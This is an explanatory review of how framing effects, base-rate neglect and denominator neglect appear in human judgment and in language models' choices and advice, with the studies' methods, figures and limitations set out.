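# Framing effects, base-rate neglect and denominator neglect in language models' judgments

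## What are these three biases, and how is a language model tested for them?

Framing effects, base-rate neglect and denominator neglect are three ways the presentation of a number changes how people interpret it. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words or formats, such as "95% survive" instead of "5% die". Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common a condition or event is in the relevant population (its base rate) when judging a probability from new evidence. Denominator neglect, also called ratio bias, is judging a ratio by its numerator and giving too little weight to its denominator. Psychologists have found all three in students, patients and doctors for decades.

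A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People now ask these assistants to interpret drug-trial results and screening statistics, and if the answer depends on wording, two people with the same facts can get different advice. Researchers have therefore tested models on the psychologists' problems. The details of these problems matter, including their weak points, because the tests on models share them.

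### Gains and losses

The best-known framing problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under programme A "200 people will be saved", while programme B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C "400 people will die", while under programme D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

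A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, which saves an average of one third of the 600 people, or 200, as many as the certain option. The two versions differ only in gain-loss framing, which means stating the same outcome by what is kept or by what is lost. The framing gap is the difference in percentage points between how often people choose an option under one frame and how often they choose it under the other. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 points.

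Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people value outcomes as changes from a reference point and that each further unit of change matters less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain option. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths, and 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble.

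Experience and reflection do little to remove the effect. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that it is as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones, and that it persists when the same person answers both versions within a few minutes. People who saw their conflicting answers were puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and take risk when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compare the effect to a perceptual illusion more than to an arithmetic error. It also appears in treatment choices. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that, in all three populations they tested, surgery was substantially more attractive relative to radiation therapy when outcomes were given as the probability of living rather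 than the probability of dying.

A framing effect also doesn't need emotive words like "die". In another of Kahneman and Tversky's pairs, played for real money, a player has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage and must decide in advance whether to take 30 dollars for certain or an 80% chance of 45 dollars if they get there. 74% chose the 30 dollars. Over both stages, the choice is between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 45 dollars. When the experimenters presented it that way, only 42% chose the 30 dollars. People seem to have ignored the first stage, which was the same for both options, and treated the 30 dollars as certain.

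### Relative and absolute risk

The same change in risk can be described in more ways, and some of them leave out information. For example, a drug might lower the risk of an illness from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Here $p_0$ is the risk without the drug and $p_1$ is the risk with it.

The relative risk reduction is the fall as a share of the original risk:

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0} = \frac{0.0002 - 0.0001}{0.0002} = 50\%$$

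The absolute risk reduction is the original risk minus the new one:

$$p_0 - p_1 = 0.0001$$

which is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug, on average, for one of them to avoid the illness:

$$\frac{1}{p_0 - p_1} = 10{,}000$$

An advertiser could truthfully claim that this drug halves the risk, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that 9,999 out of 10,000 people who take it get no benefit from it.

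A relative figure alone is not enough to calculate the absolute one. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, illustrate this with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40% in both moderate-risk and mild-risk patients. But without treatment, about 20% of the moderate-risk patients would have had a stroke, compared with 1.5% of the mild-risk patients, so the number needed to treat to prevent one stroke was 13 in the moderate-risk group and 167 in the mild-risk group.

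A randomised survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva shows how much the format sways people. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit*, a summary in an American College of Physicians publication, reports the results. All participants read about the same hypothetical trial of an old drug and a new one, in one of four formats, and judged whether the new drug was more effective.

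| How the result read | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All of these together | 69.8% | 71.2% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant, although the researchers had expected the doctors to do better. The survival and mortality rows are also a gain-loss pair, so counting the dead instead of the living changed the doctors' results by 16.5 points.

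The jump to 93.8% may not all be bias, because a reader who sees only "reduced by a third" can't know that the original risk was 6% and may reasonably have imagined something larger. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante tested this in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* (2013). They gave 95 Italian hospital physicians one of three accounts of a fictitious blood-pressure drug and asked them to rate its effectiveness from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.22 for the absolute version (mortality fell from 7.8% to 6.3%) and 2.07 for the relative version (a fall of 20.3%). The third group read the relative figure together with the 7.8% starting risk, which is enough to work out the final risk, but they apparently didn't do the calculation, and their average was 2.24. So missing information doesn't explain the effect, at least in this small sample.

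The gap was even wider among general practitioners in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*. When asked whether they would take medication to cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% agreed. When the medication was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% agreed. Both descriptions fit a drop in risk from 2% to 1%.

### Denominators

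The standard test for denominator neglect uses jelly beans. One tray holds 10 beans, of which 1 is red, and another holds 100, of which 9 are red. You choose a tray, draw a bean without looking, and win if it is red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% compared with 9%. In a 1994 experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, 61% of people chose the large tray, and 40% still did so when it held only 7 red beans.

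*A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012) describes several explanations for this choice. One is that people get confused because the winning beans are counted both separately and as part of the total, so they compare only the numbers of winning beans and prefer nine to one.

People might also choose the worse tray out of carelessness, whichever tray that is. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Innumeracy and incentives*. Their participants chose between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100 over 300 rounds. The large urn had a slightly lower share of winning marbles in about half of the rounds, as in the jelly-bean problem, and a slightly higher share in the others. People chose correctly 59.0% of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5% of the time when the large one was. The bias is real, but it accounts only for the difference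 between those two figures. When the large urn was better, people still picked the small one 24.5% of the time, and a liking for big numerators can't explain those errors. Anyone who had run only the jelly-bean version would have attributed its whole 41% error rate to ratio bias.

Passerini and colleagues found another weakness in the test. In some versions the odds are equal, 1 in 10 against 10 in 100, and a preference for the large tray counts as the bias. In the traditional wording of these versions, people read that they may have a feeling about which is more likely, even though they know the proportions are identical. They then choose between two answers, with no option for "no preference". In one experiment, adding that option was the only change the researchers made, and the bias disappeared.

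Denominators can also mislead people who do look at them. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, warn against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the bigger number. They recommend giving both risks out of the same total.

### Base rates

The usual problem for base-rate neglect is about a woman with a positive mammogram. One per cent of the women screened have breast cancer. The probability of a positive test is 80% if a woman has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. How likely is it that this woman has cancer?

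Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write $H$ for having cancer and $D$ for a positive test. Then

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(D \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

where $P(D \mid H)$ means the probability of a positive test given cancer. With the numbers filled in:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} = \frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.095} \approx 7.8\%$$

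Most people expect a much higher figure. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite Eddy's finding that 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, point out that the correct answer is low because the base rate is low. If the base rate were 10% instead of 1%, the same test would give an answer of about 48%.

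The same calculation is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people drawn from one population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 also test positive. That makes 103 women who test positive, of whom 8, or 7.8%, have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this sort to 60 students unfamiliar with Bayes' rule. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right, allowing for a slip in the final division, and the student's written work showed a Bayesian method. By this standard, 16% of answers were Bayesian when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found a similar increase among physicians, from 8% near the correct answer to the mammography problem with probabilities to 46% with frequencies.

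Stating a problem in natural frequencies does not cure base-rate neglect. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, start from the finding that only 24% of people solve problems presented this way. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

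The frequency version also changes what the problem tests. The 8 and the 95 already reflect the base rate, because so few of the women have cancer. A person who ignores the line "10 out of 1,000 have cancer" and divides 8 by 103 still gets the right answer. A good score with natural frequencies is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model has learned to use base rates.

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones because they can show which mistake was made. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's data, some students repeated the 80%, and some subtracted the false-positive rate from it, which gives 70.4% in the mammography problem. Both methods ignore the base rate, and either would fit the estimates of Eddy's physicians. The most common mistake, however, was to multiply the base rate by 80%, which gives 0.8% and ignores the false positives. If a researcher records only "correct" or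 "incorrect", all of these mistakes look like base-rate neglect, even the last one, which uses the base rate and gives an answer ten times too low.

### Two prompts, the same facts

To test a language model for a framing effect, a researcher writes two prompts that state the same facts and differ only in the frame. The model answers each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. The researcher calculates how often it picks the certain option under each frame and subtracts one rate from the other. When the answer is a rating or a probability, the researcher instead compares the average answers, or the shares of answers that are close enough to the correct one.

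Tests for framing effects rely on a rule that Kahneman and Tversky call invariance: if two versions of a problem are recognisably equivalent when shown together, they should produce the same preference when shown separately. Experimenters testing people must either compare two groups, which may differ, or ask the same people twice, who may remember the first version. A model that keeps no memory between conversations avoids both problems, because experimenters can show it each version in a separate conversation.

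The repetition matters because most models choose their words partly at random, so that one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the rates under the two frames and each prompt gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}{n}}$$

If a model picks the certain option about half the time, 100 runs per frame give the gap between frames a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes close to 800 runs per frame. A gap as wide as the students' 50 points would show up with far fewer runs, but smaller gaps require more.

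Eight hundred runs sample one model, not eight hundred people. They measure very precisely how that model responds to one pair of texts, but they give little evidence of how it would respond if the disease were replaced with a flood or a factory closure. To test that, the researcher has to write more pairs. More pairs are needed even more when the researcher turns down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the gap on a single pair tends to be either nothing or 100 points.

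The human experiments also show several mistakes to avoid when writing pairs of prompts. "50% lower risk" leaves out the starting risk that "from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000" includes, so a model that reacts differently to the two may be responding sensibly to the missing information. Marcatto and colleagues' remedy of stating the starting risk in both versions works just as well in a prompt. A jelly-bean test needs its mirror image, because a model might favour the large tray, the small one, or whichever comes first in the text. Dale and colleagues placed their two urns on the left and right at random, and swapping the order of the options in a prompt serves the same purpose. When two options are equal, the model needs a way to say so, or the researcher will record a preference that the model was forced to state.

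### Wrong answers and inconsistent ones

The mammography problem and the 1-in-10 against 9-in-100 form of the jelly-bean problem both have correct answers, so a single prompt is enough to reveal a mistake on either. The second prompt changes the format to show whether it contributed to the mistake.

The disease problem has no correct answer because both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone can always choose the certain programme out of caution, or always choose the gamble, without making an error. The error is choosing the certain programme when the prompt counts survivors and the gamble when it counts deaths. One answer under one frame therefore can't show whether a model is biased, and a model that always picks the certain programme under both frames has a framing gap of zero. The same applies to ratings of how effective a drug seems. Nobody can say whether a drug that lowers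 mortality from 7.8% to 6.3% deserves a 1 or a 2 on Marcatto and colleagues' scale, but it should get the same rating however the result is worded.

A model can be consistent across frames and still be wrong. One that answers 80% to the mammography problem in both formats is consistent, but its answer is about ten times too high. A model that answers 80% with probabilities and 7.8% with frequencies is inconsistent but more accurate, since it is right half the time. Where a problem has a correct answer, a model that gives it under every frame is necessarily consistent. A small gap between frames can even come from a model whose answers don't depend on the numbers. For example, a model that chose between the disease programmes by coin toss would show no framing effect.

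Inconsistent answers can be an error even when each is defensible alone, because together they can leave a person worse off. Kahneman and Tversky showed this by giving 150 people two decisions to consider together. One was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25% chance of gaining 1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 1,000. As in the disease problem, most people played safe on the gain and gambled on the loss, with 73% choosing that combination. It gives a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The opposite combination, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is better by 10 dollars whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two totals side by side, all of them chose the better one.

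## Do models decide differently when the same outcome is put as a gain or as a loss?

Most models tested so far decide differently when the same outcome is put as a gain or as a loss, and some show a wider gap than people do. In an early case from 2023, Binz and Schulz found a framing effect in OpenAI's GPT-3 on classic psychology problems, according to Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 a lung-cancer case like the one McNeil and colleagues had given people in 1982. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures.

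Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that Wang and Redelmeier told the model to answer as a clinician with a particular specialty, years in practice, gender and place of work. They made up 500 of these clinicians and gave each one both versions of ten cases, including the lung-cancer case. GPT-4's gap was 63 points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. But the clinicians' characteristics made little difference to the answers, so the experiment came close to giving GPT-4 the same two prompts 500 times each, which is a weak basis for comparing it with doctors in general. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the lung-cancer case.

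### Choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand used more models and more pairs of texts. They wrote four scenarios, each with something at risk: 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the chance of saving everything is 1 in 3, so the options are equal on average, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In the other two scenarios, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%, so the better option can't be determined.

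Of the four original scenarios, the outbreak and the fund use gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire use loss wording. With only these four, a model that was more careful with people and money than with equipment and trees would appear to have a framing effect even if the wording had no effect on it. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite wording.

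Six models, all more than a year old at the time, made 11,519 choices in November 2026. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option when given only the scenario, and how large its framing gap was with and without extra information.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no extra information | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
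| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded percentages, so some differ by a point from the subtraction.)

When given no extra information, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gaps range from 27 to 79 percentage points, compared with 50 for Tversky and Kahneman's students. Each percentage is based on 120 runs, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Gemini had the smallest gap, with a 95% interval of 18 to 36 points.

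These models had to reply with a single letter, and Gemini ran with its reasoning step switched off. This probably affected their answers, since Ge and colleagues (2026) found reasoning models largely insensitive to the frame in choices of this kind. The effect also doesn't always run in the same direction as in people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found the opposite effect in all seven models tested on management decisions.

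### What happened when the models could read more

A model often has more information than a three-sentence story provides, so Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models request more. In these runs, they gave the model the scenario and the names of seven information cards, such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and let it select up to two, three or four of them. The model then received the selected cards, each with a line about both options, and made its choice.

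In all six models, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Before most of the runs, the researchers had recorded that a gap under 10 points would matter little in practice, and they required the whole 95% interval to lie within that limit. Only Qwen3 with two cards and GPT-4.1 with four met this standard, out of 18 combinations of model and number of cards.

The drop from no cards to two is also hard to interpret, as Chandramouli and Gernand admit. The prompt format changed along with the information, because models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them. The cards also favour the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the safe programme works immediately, while the risky one takes about two weeks and has unknown side effects if everyone receives it. At the three-card and four-card limits, every model opened the "Worst case" card, which describes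 how the gamble can fail, in at least 90% of runs.

This slant could narrow the gap without making a model less sensitive to wording. With cards, all six models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so they had almost no room to choose it more often. An extra argument for safety could therefore raise the rate only under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation. Its gap fell from 27 percentage points with no cards to 7 with four, but in the researchers' regression, loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice by a factor of about eight in both conditions (the four-card estimate is imprecise).

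The "Benefits" card counts what each option saves, and the "Worst case" card counts what it loses. A model that opens both has also read the scenario in both frames, which may help independently of the added facts. Separating these explanations would require a set of cards that favours neither option.

The comparison between two cards and four is cleaner because the prompt format stays the same. From two cards to four, the gap narrowed by 7 to 13 points in four models. It widened by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was then wider than with no cards. The slant of the cards can't explain GPT-4o-mini's increase, since under loss wording it gambled more often when the prompt gave it more arguments against gambling.

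The two larger GPT models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had gaps of no more than 2 points on the original four scenarios once they had cards, but their gaps on the mirrored scenarios with two cards were 22 and 29 points. Nearly all of the difference came from one text, the outbreak in which 400 people "will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs of that text, and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. Without the outbreak, neither model's gap exceeded 3 points at any number of cards.

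Chandramouli and Gernand suggest two reasons. The text closely resembles the well-known disease problem, so the models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data, or the explicit mention of deaths may itself have an effect. They also note that the two versions may not be exactly equivalent, because the gain version gives the number of people saved without stating that the rest will die. But GPT-4o-mini showed a framing effect even when no deaths were involved. It gambled most with the reserve fund, taking the safe option in all 90 runs when the text described money preserved and in 19 of 90 when it described money lost.

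Small changes of wording also affected the gap. Each original scenario had two paraphrases with the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. With no cards, the gap varied between the original and the paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with one set of sentences may therefore predict the gap with another set poorly.

The experiment also included 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards in each of the original scenarios. When they opened at most one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points when calculated from unrounded figures. There was no clear gap among decisions made after opening more cards. This doesn't show that information removes the bias in people, because the students decided for themselves how many cards to open and saw only the unmirrored scenarios,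 always with the gains first. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions. They may have been getting tired by the time they reached the loss scenarios, or they may have cared less about storms and forests. The 19-point gap also can't be compared with the models' gaps, because the models saw every topic in both frames.

### Asking for advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to take a treatment or invest their savings than to ask it to choose between two ways of handling an imaginary outbreak. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the frame changes models' answers to such everyday questions.

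The study used 240 scenarios, 60 each in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version says there is a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version says there is a 40% chance that it will not. Both end by asking what to do. A third, neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each version was presented with the chance of success at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5, and explain itself briefly.

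Seven models answered the prompts. Each group of answers covers one model, one scenario and one probability. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of the 6,644 groups, but it reversed completely, from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes", in only 42 groups (0.63%).

Almost all of the 2,153 changes were into or out of "uncertain". Switching from gain wording to loss wording, which mentioned failure, moved 1,301 answers from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". So 92% of the changes were one step towards caution. Counting only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have shown almost no framing effect, but the difference between "no" and "uncertain" may well decide what the person asking does.

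The rates differ a good deal between models:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
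| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure, but the other six models still average about 27% of recommendations.

The average risk rating rose by only 0.285 points on the five-point scale, yet many recommendations changed, probably in part because the prompts leave so much out. They don't say how good the good outcome would be or how bad the bad one, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer. A model that is close to choosing "no" instead can switch after a small change in how it rates the risk. The 32.4% is therefore partly a result of how little the prompts contain, and a detailed medical case might produce a different figure.

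Wording made the most difference when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The models' ratings of their own confidence showed a similar pattern. Loss wording raised them by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success and lowered them slightly at 80%. Zhang and colleagues don't establish the cause. It may be that when success is unlikely, the loss version states the high chance of failure directly ("80% chance that it will not"), while the gain version mentions only the 20%.

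### Noise, rewording and human readers

Some of these changes could have been ordinary variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three of the models on 32 scenarios, which they rewrote to sound more like a real person's question. They ran each prompt three times. Even with the temperature at zero, two runs of the same prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time. A run with the gain wording and a run with the loss wording differed 34.3% of the time, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the effect. When the prompt stated both probabilities in one fixed form, a method called probability canonicalization, the disagreement between wordings fell almost to the rate between identical prompts.

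The rewriting barely changed the overall rate, but it changed the order of the models. On the full set of template prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23% against 33%. On the rewritten prompts, Claude's rate was 32% and Gemini's was 14%. The rewritten prompts covered fewer scenarios, which may partly explain the change. Either way, the figures don't reliably rank the models in the middle of the table.

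Because a model's rating of its own answer might mean very little, the researchers also had three annotators read 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or frame had produced them. On a five-point scale, the annotators rated the answers to loss prompts as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23), but not as significantly more certain. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and their scores matched the models' own ratings fairly well for risk but weakly for directiveness.

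Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether any recommendation was right. Most of the scenarios have no single right answer, because the best choice depends on what the person wants and how much loss they can bear.

### Why gambles and advice measure different things

Loss wording made the models take more risks in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but it made them advise against a risky action more often in Zhang and colleagues' prompts.

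Both results make sense given the alternatives in each problem. In the outbreak, loss wording presents the safe option as 400 certain deaths, which only the gamble might avoid. The person considering the startup faces no certain loss. Only the investment comes with a probability, so describing how it might fail makes it look worse and keeping the money look better. Psychologists call the outbreak effect risky-choice framing. The effect on the startup advice is closer to attribute framing, in which something seems better or worse depending on whether its good or bad side is described, as with "95% survive" and "5% die". Wang and Redelmeier's lung-cancer result resembles the startup advice, since mortality figures made GPT-4 less likely to choose surgery.

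The measured effect also depends on which answers are allowed. Chandramouli and Gernand's models had to choose A or B. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the options are equal on average, so a slight preference can decide nearly every run. A weak preference could therefore produce a gap of 79 points. Zhang and colleagues' models could also answer "uncertain", and most of the shift was to that answer. If they could only answer "yes" or "no", some of those shifts would presumably have been reversals.

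There is also direct evidence that a model's choices between gambles are poor predictors of the advice it gives. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used three methods to measure how willing 29 models were to take risks. The models chose between lotteries and guaranteed payments, filled in psychologists' questionnaires about risk, and answered 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. Another language model judged which answers gave riskier advice. The questionnaires predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the lottery choices didn't.

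Models often treat a small lottery as a maths problem. When Fish and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 10 dollars and a sure payment, many calculated the lottery's average payout and chose whichever option was worth more. Models that gave quite different career advice therefore gave the same answers about lotteries, and differences appeared only when the prizes reached 1,000 dollars or more. The study didn't vary the gain or loss wording, so its result concerns a model's general attitude to risk. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model with no framing gap on gambles will give consistent advice.

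In money gambles, models also show little of people's well-known dislike of losses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates that nine models weigh a loss between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. Models could still show a framing gap, because prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem works even if losses and gains weigh the same.

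### Newer models

The models in these gain-loss experiments are old by late 2026 standards, and tests of newer ones have mostly looked at other effects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), for example, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on anchoring, sunk costs and confirmation bias, but not on gain-loss framing. It did find that presentation matters. When a search tool listed a document supporting a wrong answer first, rather than one supporting the right answer, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. The order made no difference to either model when it received all the documents in full at the start.

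Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, come closer to the question. They offered four models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. They then reworded the prompt in 37 ways that kept the information the same, such as writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50%". With the most extreme fifth of the results left out, the switching point didn't move in GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, but it moved by 0.004 tokens in Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.86 tokens in Claude Opus 5.

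Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value and choose the higher one. That should protect a model from framing effects when one option is better on average. It helps less with the disease problem, where the averages are equal, so the wording could determine which option the model picks. The researchers expect language models to show framing effects like people's, and say the subject needs a fuller analysis.

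In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) ran a true gain-loss test on Jev, a recent model. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option, for other software to use, and doesn't write text. On a version of the classic problem, it chose the certain option in all 500 runs under gain wording and in 97% of 500 runs under loss wording, a framing gap of 3 percentage points by the usual measure.

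Loss wording changed Jev's probabilities far more than its choices. In the first scenario, it raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by an average of 34 points, which lowered the probability of the certain option from about 95% to about 60%. The certain option was still the more probable one on average, so Jev's choice rarely changed. In a second scenario, adapted from the first, Jev chose the certain option every time, but loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the scenario, and counting only choices would have missed the effect in both. In the first scenario, a program that acts on Jev's choice only when its probability is above, say, 80% would act under gain wording but not under loss wording.

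## Do models treat relative risks, absolute risks and different denominators consistently?

No one appears to have published an experiment that compares a model's judgments of the same trial result stated as a relative risk and as an absolute risk. Researchers have tested denominator neglect a few times, with mixed results. The rest of the evidence concerns related skills: how models handle counts, what numbers they attach to words like "rare", and whether they pass numbers on at all.

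The gap is surprising because these formats affect people strongly. In the Geneva survey, "reduced by a third" persuaded far more doctors than the survival figures did. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a review that similarly found that people agree to a treatment more readily when they read relative risks than absolute ones.

### Two trays of marbles

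The most direct tests of denominator neglect come from research on "digital twins", in which a language model answers survey questions as if it were a particular person. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans, including a version of the jelly-bean problem. People choose between a small tray with 1 black marble and 9 white ones and a large tray with 8 black and 92 white, and win two dollars if they draw a black marble. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 8% with the large one, but 36% of people chose the large tray, and 38% did when the same people answered again about two weeks later.

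Toubia and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to other questions and asked it to answer the marble question as that person would. A significant share of these simulated "twins" also chose the large tray, so the researchers count the bias as reproduced by the model.

GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to imitate people, and the profiles included each person's answers to a numeracy test. If the model picked the worse tray for someone who had done badly on that test, it may have made a good prediction. Its choices therefore don't show that it would pick the large tray when it isn't imitating someone.

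The twins didn't copy every human error, however. Another question described a flu with a 10% chance of killing you and a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing you. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. In a guessing game where the best strategy is to name the more common outcome every time, about 30% of people did so, while the twins always did. So something besides the instruction to imitate people may have contributed to the marble error. GPT-4.1-mini may have trouble comparing fractions with different denominators (the vaccine question gave both risks out of 100), or it may have learned from its training text that people like the large tray. Asking it the marble question without a profile would help separate these explanations.

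Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built digital twins of the same people with six other models. DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 2.5 Max, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it showed no denominator neglect. DeepSeek V4-Flash may have been an exception, but the paper's wording of the result is ambiguous. It also behaved most like people overall, reproducing 11 of the 16 effects Zhang and Ma looked for, while the other models reproduced 5 to 7.

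More than a third of the people the five models played chose the wrong tray, but the models avoided the bias. They therefore failed as replacements for survey respondents, though the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to judge numbers.

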